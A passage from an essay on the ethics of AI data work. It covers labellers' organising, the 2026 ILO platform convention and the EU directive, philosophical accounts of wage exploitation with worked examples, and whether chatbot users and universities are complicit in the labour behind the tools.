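Kenyan annotators have also organised. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members in October 2025, when it was planning a code of conduct for labelling platforms. It has also been drafting model contracts, and in February 2026 it held one of its largest recruitment events. There is little evidence so far that platforms have raised pay or changed their practices in response. Calling a strike is difficult because a platform could send the same tasks to workers in the Philippines.

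American workers have won more where they share an employer. In 2024, workers at the consulting firm Accenture who write help material for Google secured a contract through the Alphabet Workers Union. It guarantees remote work and six weeks of severance pay, and bans invasive monitoring software. Workers have also sued Scale AI in the United States, accusing it of withholding pay, misclassifying employees as contractors and exposing people to traumatic content without adequate protection. Scale AI declined to comment to AFP on the cases.

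### New rules for platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) covers online work, self-employed workers and intermediaries in subcontracting chains, so it should apply to most crowdworkers who label data. It is less clear whether it covers staff in an outsourcing firm's office, because it defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work.

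The treaty's pay protections are weak for the workers who most need them. Platforms must pay everyone in full and on time, but only employees are entitled to the minimum wage. Governments need only consider extending this right to self-employed workers, who include most crowdworkers. Governments must also take steps to ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on how they work rather than on what their contracts call them.

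Other provisions address common complaints among data workers. Workers may leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in serious and imminent danger. De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this can cover harmful online content. Employers may well reply that the danger from disturbing images is rarely imminent. Workers can also ask for a written explanation when an automated decision seriously affects their access to work, and for a review when a platform closes their account or withholds money. These rules might have helped the Outlier worker who lost three months of work.

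The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention binds only countries that ratify it. These countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they give reasons.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions. Platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

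Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, that only four had done so. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania. About half of the other governments were still debating legislation. Unions warn that some countries plan to use the change to weaken existing labour laws.

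It is too early to tell whether the directive will raise pay. It could help people who train models from home in Milan or Tallinn, if they can show that a platform controls their work. It applies only to work done in the EU, so it does not cover people who do the same tasks in Nairobi or Manila, even for a European client.

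## When low-paid data work counts as exploitation

Some of Sama's staff wanted to keep the OpenAI work even though it was harmful. Critics still call jobs like theirs exploitative. Yang (2026) writes in *An AI job boom?* that marginalised workers do supposedly automated tasks "under exploitative conditions". But if a worker chooses a job and is better off for it, it is not obvious what her employer has done wrong.

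Berkey points out in *The Exploitation of Work* that an employer who coerces, deceives or robs workers does wrong however we define exploitation. A recruiter deceives a worker by hiring her to translate Swahili while knowing that the job is to moderate violent videos. A platform that keeps the pay for finished tasks steals from the people who did them. It is harder to judge whether a job is exploitative when its terms are honest, the employer pays in full, and the worker can't get a better one.

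Taking advantage of someone is exploitation in the moral sense only when it is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who fairly uses a weakness in an opponent's defence. Philosophers disagree about what makes taking advantage unfair, and their theories give very different answers about what a client should pay.

### The nonworseness claim

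The nonworseness claim, which Alan Wertheimer named in 1996, holds that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides and harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal at all. Matt Zwolinski and others have used it to defend sweatshops. Applied to data work, the argument runs:

1. A developer may decline to hire a particular worker.
2. The worker accepts a low-paid job voluntarily and benefits from it.
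3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides and harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. So hiring her at a low wage is no worse than not hiring her.
5. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
6. Therefore, the developer may hire her at a low wage.

*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022) gives the example of two electronics firms, one that uses Chinese sweatshops and one that uses automated factories in California. People condemn the first and praise the second, although only the first has done anything for poor workers in China. Similarly, a developer that replaces its Kenyan labellers with software avoids the charge of exploitation, but the labellers lose their income.

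*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong if the workers' consent is valid. But the puzzle can also count against the firm in California. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that exploitation may be as bad as it seems and neglect worse than people think. Anyone who takes that view will question the first premise, though most critics dispute the third.

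### Dividing the gain

Suppose an hour of labelling is worth $12.00 to a client after its other costs. The worker would do it for as little as $1.50, and the client pays her $2.00. Together they gain $10.50 from the deal ($12.00 − $1.50). The worker gets $0.50 of this, or about 5%, and the client gets $10.00. Under the nonworseness claim, any wage she accepts is permissible, even $1.50.

Kates objects that defenders of the claim treat wages as if they were gifts. Someone who bakes a cake alone may give his neighbour as thin a slice as he likes. But if he supplies the oven and flour and she does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them, and she is entitled to a fair share even if she agreed to less. Labels are also a joint product. Kates thinks each side's share should be proportionate to its contribution, but doesn't say how to measure contributions. If the worker deserved a third of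 the gain, her wage would be $1.50 + $3.50 = $5.00.

Defenders of sweatshops reply that a worker can waive her claim to a fair share to get the job. Kates answers that this would weaken the position of others holding out for a fair wage, at least when many people are competing for few jobs. Much crowdwork fits this condition, but the answer is harsh because it seems to require the poorest worker to turn down $2.00 for the sake of the others. Putting the duty on the client makes more sense, because the client would lose only part of its profit.

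If the gains are split equally, the fair wage is halfway between the worker's minimum of $1.50 and the employer's maximum of $12, or $6.75, and each side gains $5.25. In *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*, Kuyumcuoğlu (2023) objects that this method ignores why the worker's minimum is so low. If she were more desperate and would accept $0.50, the "fair" wage would fall to $6.25.

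Bargaining theory can make this problem worse. John Nash's bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in wellbeing. Suppose the client's wellbeing rises in step with its profit, but the worker's rises with the logarithm of her wage, so that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. The Nash wage is then about $5.30, which gives her less than half of the gain because the first few dollars matter so much to her.

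An unequal split can't explain every case of exploitation either. If a stranger charges a hiker dying of thirst $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker values his life at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain. Yet the stranger seems to be the exploiter. An exploiter therefore doesn't have to take most of the gain, but a 5% share could still be unfair to a labeller.

Wertheimer thought a fair price was the one that would arise in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress, so a price could be unfair even if both sides accepted it. John Locke had held a similar view, thinking it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor, but acceptable to sell corn for more in a town close to famine if that was the going rate there. By this reasoning, a client may pay all its workers in Nairobi less than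 workers in Ohio, but may not pay one of them less because it knows her rent is due.

If thousands of equally able people would do the labelling for $2.00, that is probably the competitive wage, and Wertheimer's standard permits it. The competitive wage could be higher than that if one platform controls most of the work or hides what clients would pay. The standard therefore protects workers against monopoly and trickery but gives them little protection against low wages caused by widespread poverty.

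### Respect and power

Ruth Sample argues that people exploit others when they benefit from them without respecting their value, for instance by ignoring their basic needs. On this account, an employer with a continuing relationship to a worker must pay her enough to live on if it can. If a living wage in her city is $4.00 an hour, paying her $2.00 is exploitative. This account is hard to apply to crowdwork, since a client who buys ten minutes of labelling from a stranger can hardly owe her a living. But the client could still pay a rate that would support her if she worked full-time.

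Respect must depend on more than motive. Berkey imagines a sweatshop owner who pays slightly more than he has to because he cares about his workers. He isn't treating them as mere tools, but most people would still call him an exploiter if he could easily afford to pay much more.

Other philosophers emphasise power. Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as enriching oneself by using another person's vulnerability. Gilabert argues in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* that A exploits B by using greater power to benefit from B in ways that violate solidarity, which requires A to care about B's freedom and wellbeing too. In one of his examples, an employer and a worker get 3 and 2 units of benefit without a deal, 7 and 3 under an exploitative deal, and 6 and 4 under a fairer one. The worker accepts 3 because it is better than 2, and the employer can insist on 7 because it can wait.

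A labelling client is in a similar position if it can replace a worker within minutes while she needs the money by Friday. On these accounts the $2.00 wage is exploitative, but no particular wage is sure to fix the problem. A union, a notice period or unemployment benefits might help as much as a pay rise, because they would make it easier for her to refuse bad terms. Ferguson reports in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* that people across the political spectrum also understand exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

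### Marx, past injustice and duties to the poor

Karl Marx held that workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and that business owners keep the rest, called surplus value. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) explains that the wage contract hides this by looking like a fair exchange. If the labeller's work created the whole $12, she would cover her $2 wage in the first ten minutes of the hour and work the other fifty for the client. Marx measured the rate of exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages, which here gives $10 ÷ $2, or 500%. A client could raise the rate by making her work faster for the same pay.

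Marx's calculation assumes that labour is the source of all value, which most economists now reject. G. A. Cohen replied that the charge of exploitation needs only a weaker claim, that workers make the products that have value and owners take part of that value. But engineers and managers also help to make a chatbot, so the Marxian wage would be $12 minus whatever their labour contributes, with nothing deducted for owners who only supply money. Another difficulty is that taxes to support children and sick people also take some of what workers produce, and few people call that exploitation.

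On Hillel Steiner's theory, an employer exploits a worker if an earlier injustice, by the employer or anyone else, lets it pay her less than it would otherwise have to. If the labeller accepts $2.00 because a corrupt government seized her family's farm, the client is exploiting her even if it had nothing to do with the seizure. If she accepts it only because many other people have the same skills, and none of them has suffered an injustice, $2.00 is not exploitative. This test is hard to apply to a whole country because nobody knows what wages in Kenya would be if Britain had never colonised it.

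Berkey rejects the idea that a company may do nothing for the poor. On this view, a company has no duty to hire any particular applicant, but it has a duty to give up some profit to benefit people in her position. If it should give up half of its $10.00 gain, it could raise her wage to $7.00 or spend the $5.00 on others like her. This view also explains how exploitation can wrong people who didn't get the job, since the company can pay so little partly because they are waiting to take it.

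| Account | Is $2.00 exploitative? | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonworseness claim (Zwolinski) | No | Any wage she accepts, from $1.50 |
| Competitive price (Wertheimer) | Only if a competitive market would pay more | The competitive wage, perhaps $2.00 |
| Share by contribution (Kates) | Very probably | $5.00 if she deserves a third of the gain |
| Equal split | Yes | $6.75 |
| Basic needs (Sample) | Yes, if she can't live on it | $4.00, if that is a living wage |
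| Power (Vrousalis, Gilabert) | Yes | Better pay and a real ability to refuse |
| Marxian (Cohen) | Yes | $12 minus the value of others' labour |
| Past injustice (Steiner) | Only if injustice lowered her wage | What she would earn without the injustice |
| Duty to benefit the poor (Berkey) | Yes, if the client does too little for people like her | $7.00, or $5.00 an hour spent on others like her |

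Kuyumcuoğlu concludes from a similar comparison that no theory counts every sweatshop as exploitative, so critics should find other grounds for protest. Under most of these theories, a low wage doesn't prove exploitation, because it also depends on what the work is worth to the client and what else the worker could do. But critics could still accuse particular companies of exploitation, and could do so more precisely if developers published what they pay their suppliers.

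Intermediaries complicate the calculation. Suppose the client pays an outsourcing firm $12 per hour of work, and the firm spends $8 of it on offices and managers. After subtracting the worker's fallback wage of $1.50, the firm and the worker have $2.50 to divide, and an equal split gives her a wage of $2.75. If the labels produced in that hour are worth $30 to the client, the client gains $18. Judging only the deal between the worker and her direct employer therefore leaves out the company that gains the most.

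### Is exploitation on digital platforms new?

In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser argues that platforms both extend old kinds of exploitation and make new ones possible. Susser holds that taking advantage of someone is wrong if it is unfair or degrading, and thinks most gig workers who depend on the income and have no better options are exploited. Someone who drives for a ride-hailing app only to earn a little extra cash may not be.

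Crowdwork mostly resembles older kinds of piecework, which factories and farms used long before Mechanical Turk. The main change is that a client can now reach poor workers anywhere without opening an office, so workers in Nairobi and Manila can compete for the same task without ever meeting.

Susser's best example of something new is personalised pricing, in which a seller uses data about each customer to estimate the most that person will pay. A platform could do the same with wages. In Wertheimer's ideal market, nobody can use a worker's particular difficulties against her, but a platform that records which offers she accepts, and how quickly, might learn that she would work for $1.50. It could then pay her $1.51 and her neighbour $3.00 for the same task. Susser cites research on ride-hailing drivers who could not understand why they received different rates for similar trips. This research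 gives us reason to ask whether labelling platforms also personalise wages, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Would higher standards harm workers?

Zwolinski opposes stricter labour standards in poor countries because they raise the cost of employing people there, and companies may respond by leaving. The workers would then lose the best jobs available to them. Kuyumcuoğlu cites mixed evidence on job losses, with some studies finding that higher wages caused few or no layoffs and others finding more.

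In the invented case, the client would still gain $5.25 an hour at a wage of $6.75, so it would have a reason to keep hiring. But if it could get equally good labels for $3.00 an hour in another country, a minimum of $6.75 in the first country would probably send the work abroad. Minimum standards that cover many countries at once would reduce this risk, although they would not stop clients from switching to software.

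In *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, Wenner and Gray (2026) think the usual debate is badly framed. Philosophers often treat the world's injustice as fixed and ask what a company should pay "in the meantime", an approach Wenner and Gray call static non-ideal theory. They object that it hides "stage setting", in which powerful companies use or commit injustice to keep the other side's bargaining position weak.

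Their examples come from manufacturing and medicine. When China was drafting a new labour contract law, American business groups warned that the reforms would be too expensive and would damage foreign investment, and the final version protected workers less. Governments also set up export zones to attract companies that could go elsewhere, and often do not intend to enforce normal labour law there. A company that helps to create such conditions can't defend a $2.00 wage merely by pointing out that the worker's other options are worse.

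How far this applies to AI depends on what developers have done. GIZ links the concentration of data work in the Global South to constrained labour markets and high youth unemployment, which existed before chatbots. A developer that only benefits from unemployment in Nairobi has not created the conditions that make workers vulnerable, but one that lobbied for a law like the Kenyan bill to shield technology companies from contractors' claims would be helping to create them.

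Wenner and Gray do not show that higher standards never cause job losses, and someone who loses her job next month needs an income even if the economy might later become fairer. Their argument is more useful for deciding who should bear the burden. If companies helped to keep wages low, they have a duty to help repair the damage, and they still have that duty if they threaten to leave.

One can also think a wage is exploitative without wanting to ban it. David Faraci (2019) argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. A government that feared losing labelling jobs could allow the wage and improve unemployment benefits, so that workers could afford to hold out for higher pay.

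### Three harder cases

*Teaching AI Ethics 2026* (Furze, 2026) reports that firms such as Mercor pay expert contractors $60 to $120 an hour. Suppose a lawyer earns $90 an hour for correcting a model's legal advice, would accept $60, and creates $150 of value for the developer. She gets a third of the gain and can easily pay her bills, but the project could end at any time. If she has a busy practice, this insecurity is a normal risk of freelance work, and $90 may be fair compensation for it. If she has no other work, the developer can change her hours or cut her rate, and she will probably have to accept. On the accounts that emphasise power, this can be exploitation despite the high rate.

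Her case is worse if the developer's earlier products took away her other clients. Gilabert thinks exploitation is more serious when the exploiter put the other person in a weak position, and that this can matter even if nobody intended it. Wenner and Gray's idea of stage setting applies less clearly, because outcompeting lawyers with a cheaper service is not by itself an injustice.

Suppose a moderator earns a good local wage and develops post-traumatic stress disorder. Her main complaint is that the job harmed her, which a fairer share of the profits would not resolve. The nonworseness claim also does not apply to her if the job was a bad deal from the start. For example, it might pay $5,000 a year more than her next best option but carry a one in four chance of an illness that she would not accept for less than $40,000. The expected cost of the illness is $10,000, so on average the job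 leaves her $5,000 worse off.

If the job paid $15,000 more, it would be worth the risk for the worker, but the employer could still be at fault. Blurring images, turning off the sound and shortening shifts can reduce exposure to disturbing material fairly cheaply. An employer that pays extra for danger still has a duty to remove any danger it easily can, just as a building firm must provide hard hats however well it pays.

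Unpaid work isn't always exploitative. Someone who spends an evening labelling bird calls for a conservation charity may enjoy it and need nothing in return. If she would work for nothing and the labels are worth $12 an hour, an equal split would give her $6 an hour, which seems absurd if she only wants to help the birds. She isn't vulnerable, and she can stop whenever she likes. If the charity had secretly agreed to sell the labels to a surveillance company, it would have wronged her by deceiving her.

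Volunteering can also hurt other people. Kates imagines rich heirs who work in fast-food restaurants for free and put the paid staff out of work. A company that replaced paid labellers with unpaid fans would raise the same concern. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes annotation workshops whose organisers chose to acknowledge and pay the participants who continued with the project. At first they promised payment for one part of the work without naming an amount, because they were still discussing how to pay people fairly in different countries. Taking care over fairness was considerate, but a participant who needed the money could not yet judge whether the work was worth her time.

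### Consent to material nobody can describe in advance

A content moderator can give informed consent even though her employer can't predict exactly what she will see. A paramedic doesn't know which accidents she will attend, but she can learn what kinds there are, how often the bad ones happen and how they affect some of her colleagues. An employer can give a moderator the same sort of information. If the material includes child abuse or murder, the employer should say so instead of calling it "sensitive content".

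It is harder to tell an applicant how likely she is to become ill, since existing studies don't establish this. An honest employer would say the risk is serious and its size unknown. People can consent to an unknown risk, as volunteers in early drug trials do, but they need to know it is unknown. Former moderators could tell applicants a great deal, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them.

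Even a well-informed applicant may not be able to predict her own reaction. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them, and that such experiences can change what they care about. Showing applicants a few examples would help, but it would expose them to some of the same harm and would not reveal how six months of the material would affect them.

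Consent has to continue after the worker signs the contract. She needs to be able to skip an item, take a break or move to other work without losing pay. This is hard for a worker who has to get through 1,000 cases in a shift, a workload that Du and Okolo describe as not uncommon in parts of Africa and Asia. Outsiders should also check on her from time to time, because trauma can make it harder for her to recognise that something is wrong and ask for help. If leaving would mean giving up her family's income, the fact that she stays is weak evidence that she still consents.

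## Does using an AI tool make a person complicit?

Suppose the critics are right that developers took people's work without the permission they needed, and that suppliers exploit some of the workers who label and filter data. A translator who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has done neither, but she is complicit if she shares responsibility for these wrongs.

Users often see no victim. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in their academic writing, found that one kind of justification was that it harmed nobody, or nobody except the student. Someone who accepts the charges about data and labour can't say that, so she has to argue that her own use is not connected to the harm in a way that matters. The argument against her runs:

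1. Developers seriously wrong creators and data workers in making the chatbot.
2. Using the chatbot connects her to that wrong in a morally important way.
3. People should not connect themselves to a serious wrong in that way without a good enough reason.
4. Therefore, she should not use the chatbot without a good enough reason.

Critics have proposed four ways that using an AI tool might connect a person to wrongs done in making it. Her use might lead to more of those wrongs, she might be taking part in something that developers and users do together, she might be benefiting from the wrongs, or her use might express approval of them. People tend to call all four complicity, but they have different implications for someone who, say, uses a free chatbot and tells nobody.

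Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use "complicit" more narrowly in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. Her blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how much she contributes. Unlike a getaway driver in a bank robbery, a chatbot subscriber seems to contribute almost nothing to any wrongdoing.

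### One subscription among millions

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, compares two shoppers. Aisha is thinking of buying a dress from Bob, who has a single cart in a mall and tells her that his slaves made the dress. If she refuses, Bob may notice the lost sale. Carla finds a similar dress at a national retailer, which expects its sales to fluctuate and will stock the same number of dresses whether or not she buys one. Many people think both women should refuse, but only Aisha's refusal seems likely to have any effect, and a chatbot subscriber is in Carla's position.

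The usual reply, from Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan, uses the example of buying chicken. A butcher orders more chickens only after selling a certain number. If every hundredth purchase leads to an order for another hundred chickens, each customer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a hundred chickens to suffer. Multiplying the hundred chickens by that probability gives an expected effect of one chicken per purchase.

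The same reasoning applies to data work. Suppose a chatbot firm pays for ten content moderators per 100,000 subscriptions, and adds or dismisses a team of ten whenever the total crosses a multiple of 100,000. A customer who has no idea where the total stands has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a dismissal when she cancels. If each moderator works 2,000 hours a year, the expected effect is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 10 × 2,000 hours = 0.2 hours a year

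That is 12 minutes of moderation, a small but real amount.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that the chance can be much lower than this. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that buying one more shirt won't affect production, because the shirt will come out of Richard's surplus. Similarly, if the chatbot firm's subscriptions had stayed between 1,040,000 and 1,060,000 for years, the expected effect of cancelling would be far less than 12 minutes.

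*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) replies that large changes in demand clearly affect production. It cites an estimate that buying an extra million chickens leads to about 760,000 more being raised. The figure is below a million partly because higher prices put off other buyers. On average, then, each of those extra purchases adds about 0.76 of a chicken. Some purchases may add much less, but then others must add more, and a shopper rarely has reason to think that hers is among those that add the least. Richard's customer has such a reason only because he knows so much about Richard's business.

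The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through a buffer. If that number is too large to reach, an organised campaign would fail too, so the buffer is not an objection specifically to acting alone.

Buffers also matter less in a growing market. If the chatbot firm gains 100,000 subscribers a month, someone new signs up about every 26 seconds. A person who decides not to subscribe delays the hiring of each new team by 26 seconds, provided the firm hires as soon as it crosses a threshold. Over a year, twelve such delays for ten people each add up to 52 minutes of calendar time, or about 12 minutes of working time. The effect is the same size as before, but nearly certain instead of very unlikely.

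### Lost jobs or better pay?

The comparison with chickens fails because a refusal that benefits the chicken can harm the worker. A chicken that a farmer never hatches is spared a miserable life, whereas a moderator who is dismissed loses her wage. In the example, cancelling a subscription would remove an expected 12 minutes of paid work a year without raising pay for the rest. Lower demand for moderators might even weaken their bargaining position.

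Whether cutting these jobs harms the workers depends on the job. If moderation causes illness that outweighs the wage, fewer jobs mean fewer injured people, and a customer does a little good by cancelling. If the job is badly paid but still the worker's best option, as it apparently was for some of Sama's staff, a customer who cancels for the worker's sake leaves that worker slightly worse off. So even if one customer's cancellation has an expected effect, that effect may be a reason not to cancel.

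Customers can influence pay if the firm knows what they want. The ten moderators work a total of 20,000 hours a year, so raising their pay by $1 an hour would cost $20,000. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so the raise would cost about as much as losing 84 of the 100,000 subscribers. The break-even number is higher if we count what the firm saves by no longer serving them. If the firm believed that 500 customers would leave over moderators' pay, it would have a financial reason to raise it. But a firm can't distinguish one person's silent moral objection from normal market changes, as Katz says of the dress retailer. Customers are therefore more likely to improve pay by making a public demand than by quietly leaving.

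Refusing to use AI can affect creators more directly. A small publisher that pays an illustrator $300 for a cover instead of generating one makes her $300 better off, even if no one else refuses. This is a good reason to hire illustrators, but a much weaker reason for someone who would never have hired one to avoid generated pictures.

### Taking part

In his book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can share responsibility for a collective wrong without making any difference to it. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes his central principle, that I am accountable for what others do "when I intentionally participate in the wrong ...". One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. Each bomber crew intended to contribute to the destruction, even if it would have been just as bad without that crew.

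Kutz also describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer products. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims but is still complicit because he keeps working with it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's employees could be complicit in how it obtains its data.

Ordinary users are harder to count as complicit. Katz argues that Carla, a shopper, wants a dress and does not share the retailer's aim of making and selling dresses for profit. She isn't acting together with other shoppers either, because they have no common goal. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, also concludes that Kutz's theory does not cover ordinary consumers. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet usually just wants the spreadsheet fixed. A user who rates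 answers to improve the product comes closer to taking part in making it.

Katz prefers to say that Carla contributes to the wrong without making a difference to it. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. He would still have died if any one of the strangers had not thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody contributed to his death. Likewise, Carla's payment is one of many that together sustain the retailer.

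This seems right for someone who pays for a chatbot, though her contribution is tiny. Katz contrasts Carla with a person who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop and so contributes nothing. The nearest equivalent is someone who downloads a model and runs it on her own laptop. A user of a free online chatbot falls in between, because she pays nothing but may supply training data and adds to the user numbers that developers can show investors.

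### Benefiting from past and continuing wrongs

The person who takes the discarded dress still benefits from slavery. Lawford-Smith cites Avia Pasternak's view that someone who innocently benefits from an injustice should give up the benefit, while someone who knowingly seeks it out may owe the victims more than she gained. This view supports compensating the victims but doesn't obviously require the beneficiary to stop using the product.

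The debt for underpaid labour might be small. In the example, paying the moderators an extra dollar an hour would cost 20 cents per subscriber per year. If they deserved $5 an hour more, and the firm had passed all the savings on to subscribers, each subscriber would owe the moderators $1 a year. The debt to creators is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what licences for all the training data would have cost.

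A similar debate concerns whether scientists may use data from unethical medical experiments. Nazi doctors at Dachau immersed prisoners in icy water, and dozens died. Some later hypothermia researchers cited the results. Opponents argue that citing them treats torture as ordinary science and uses the victims a second time. Defenders reply that ignoring the data does not help the dead and could lead to the death of someone who falls into a cold sea. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas, from one of its reports after some of its scientists protested.

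The surgeon Robert Berger argued in 1990 that the Dachau results were too unreliable to use. His argument does not apply to reliable material such as Eduard Pernkopf's atlas of anatomy, which surgeons still consult. Its unusually accurate drawings are partly based on the bodies of people the Nazis executed. A common compromise allows the use of such material if no good alternative exists and the user acknowledges the victims.

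That compromise does not transfer easily to chatbots. The Dachau experiments ended long ago and citing them does not pay for more, but chatbot subscriptions help to pay for data work that is still going on. Mawhorter (2025) points out in *Large Language Models and Labor* that developers keep needing filtered data, both for new models and to add new information to old ones. A closer medical comparison would be buying results from a clinic that still experiments on unwilling patients, which an acknowledgement in a footnote would not excuse.

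The older debate is more relevant to a downloaded model, because the scraping and labelling behind the model are over and running it does not fund any more. Its popularity may still encourage the developer to build another model. Another difference is that many of the creators and workers are alive, so users and developers can ask them what they want and pay them what they are owed.

### Endorsing a wrong

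Using a product can also seem to express indifference to how the company made it. Katz thinks even a tiny contribution can show disregard for the victims and conflict with the buyer's own values, as when Carla believes slavery is an outrage but buys the dress anyway.

Katz argues that Carla's purchase can be disrespectful even if she buys the dress in secret and nobody finds out. If she also campaigns against sweatshops, it is hard to maintain that she doesn't care, and Katz claims only that she could show a little more concern. Katz regards the disrespect as a form of offence rather than a clear moral wrong.

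Lawford-Smith is more cautious about what purchases express. A purchase might signal that the buyer forgives an injustice, but often something else, such as price or convenience, explains it better. Most people's use of chatbots can be explained in this way. An institution's decisions send a clearer message, for instance when a university buys licences for all its students and announces a partnership with the developer.

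### De Fine Licht on universities

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, Karl de Fine Licht (2025) asks whether moral concerns about generative AI require a university to ban or heavily restrict student use of it. He focuses on labour, the environment and privacy, and suggests that similar reasoning applies to scraping. He separates difference-making arguments, according to which the university's own policy causes harm, from non-difference-making arguments, according to which participating is wrong whatever its effects, for example because it makes the university complicit or symbolically endorses injustice.

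His main reply to the difference-making arguments is that developers build general models for everyone, and would do so whether or not one university adopted them. A ban might not reduce use, since students could turn to the same tools in secret, without guidance and with weaker privacy protection. He says other universities might copy a permissive policy, but thinks they are more likely to copy Harvard or MIT than a less prestigious university.

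De Fine Licht also discusses two philosophers who warn against dismissing small effects. Derek Parfit imagined torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to a victim's pain, and John Broome argued that an act can matter morally because it raises the probability of harm. De Fine Licht answers that one university's effect on climate change is still practically zero.

The step from "very small" to "zero" is too quick, especially for labour. A university is also much larger than one subscriber. If 40,000 students each had the subscription from the earlier example, they would support 8,000 hours of moderation a year, or four full-time jobs. But a ban would probably remove those jobs rather than improve them, so de Fine Licht may still be right that concern for workers does not require a ban.

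He replies to the non-difference-making arguments that exploitation is not essential to AI, since developers could adopt fair labour standards. That is true, but slavery is not essential to dressmaking either, and slaves made the dress Carla wants to buy. Mawhorter more plausibly concludes from the same fact that people should avoid AI systems whose makers exploit others, rather than all AI. Mawhorter thinks this would still rule out all the big, free and easy-to-use models.

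De Fine Licht's other replies are stronger. He argues that a university's responsibilities should fit its educational mission, and that it can take exploitation seriously by buying tools from better employers or pressing developers to improve. Tools that others build on open models may also be further removed from the original wrong. He admits that many universities today probably fall short of this standard.

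He thinks universities acting together may have duties that a single university lacks. They are valuable customers and train many of the people AI companies want to hire. The companies often have ethical policies of their own, which makes it easier to hold them to account. He argues that universities might win better labour practices if they coordinated, so they plausibly have a responsibility to work against exploitation even if no single university has strong grounds for a ban.

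A campaign over clothing suggests that institutions can improve how a company treats workers by acting together. After Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras whose workers had recently unionised, nearly 100 American universities ended or suspended agreements that let it put their names on clothes. In November 2009 the company agreed to rehire 1,200 workers. The universities had unusual leverage because Russell needed their permission to use their names, whereas an AI developer could sell to other customers. The campaign also had a specific demand that the company could meet. A university that can't win such a demand alone can still ask others to join it.

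### Does the argument rule out computers?

De Fine Licht's last objection is that the case for restricting AI would also apply to computers, whose production involves environmental damage and exploitation too. If such wrongs gave a university a decisive reason to restrict chatbots, they would also give it a decisive reason to ban computers, and it could hardly teach or do research without them. He takes this to be a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that an argument must be mistaken because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

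The comparison refutes the rule that nobody may ever use a product with a serious wrong in its supply chain. But he is criticising an argument for only a strong "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. It isn't absurd to think that a university has such a reason to avoid computers. It also has excellent reasons to buy them, and can respond to the wrong by keeping laptops for longer or asking manufacturers where their cobalt comes from. The comparison therefore suggests that the wrong extends well beyond AI, without giving any reason to think that AI is free of it.

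A better way to compare the two products is to ask what a person would give up by going without them. Katz gives several versions of Carla's choice. If a fair-trade dress is just as nice and costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much, and Carla is a low-income mother buying a dress for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made one may be permissible. Katz is less certain about a richer Carla who would only give up some enjoyment by paying more, but leans towards thinking she should.

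The same approach gives different answers for different chatbot users. Someone who generates a comic birthday poem would lose little by writing it herself, even if her version were worse. A dyslexic office worker who relies on a chatbot to keep his job would lose far more by giving it up. Universities managed without chatbots until late 2022, so refusing them is easier than refusing computers, though it will become harder if employers expect graduates to know how to use them.

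A critic who avoids chatbots but buys a new phone every year may be inconsistent. She could fix that by keeping her phone longer.

### Bowman on strengthening the industry

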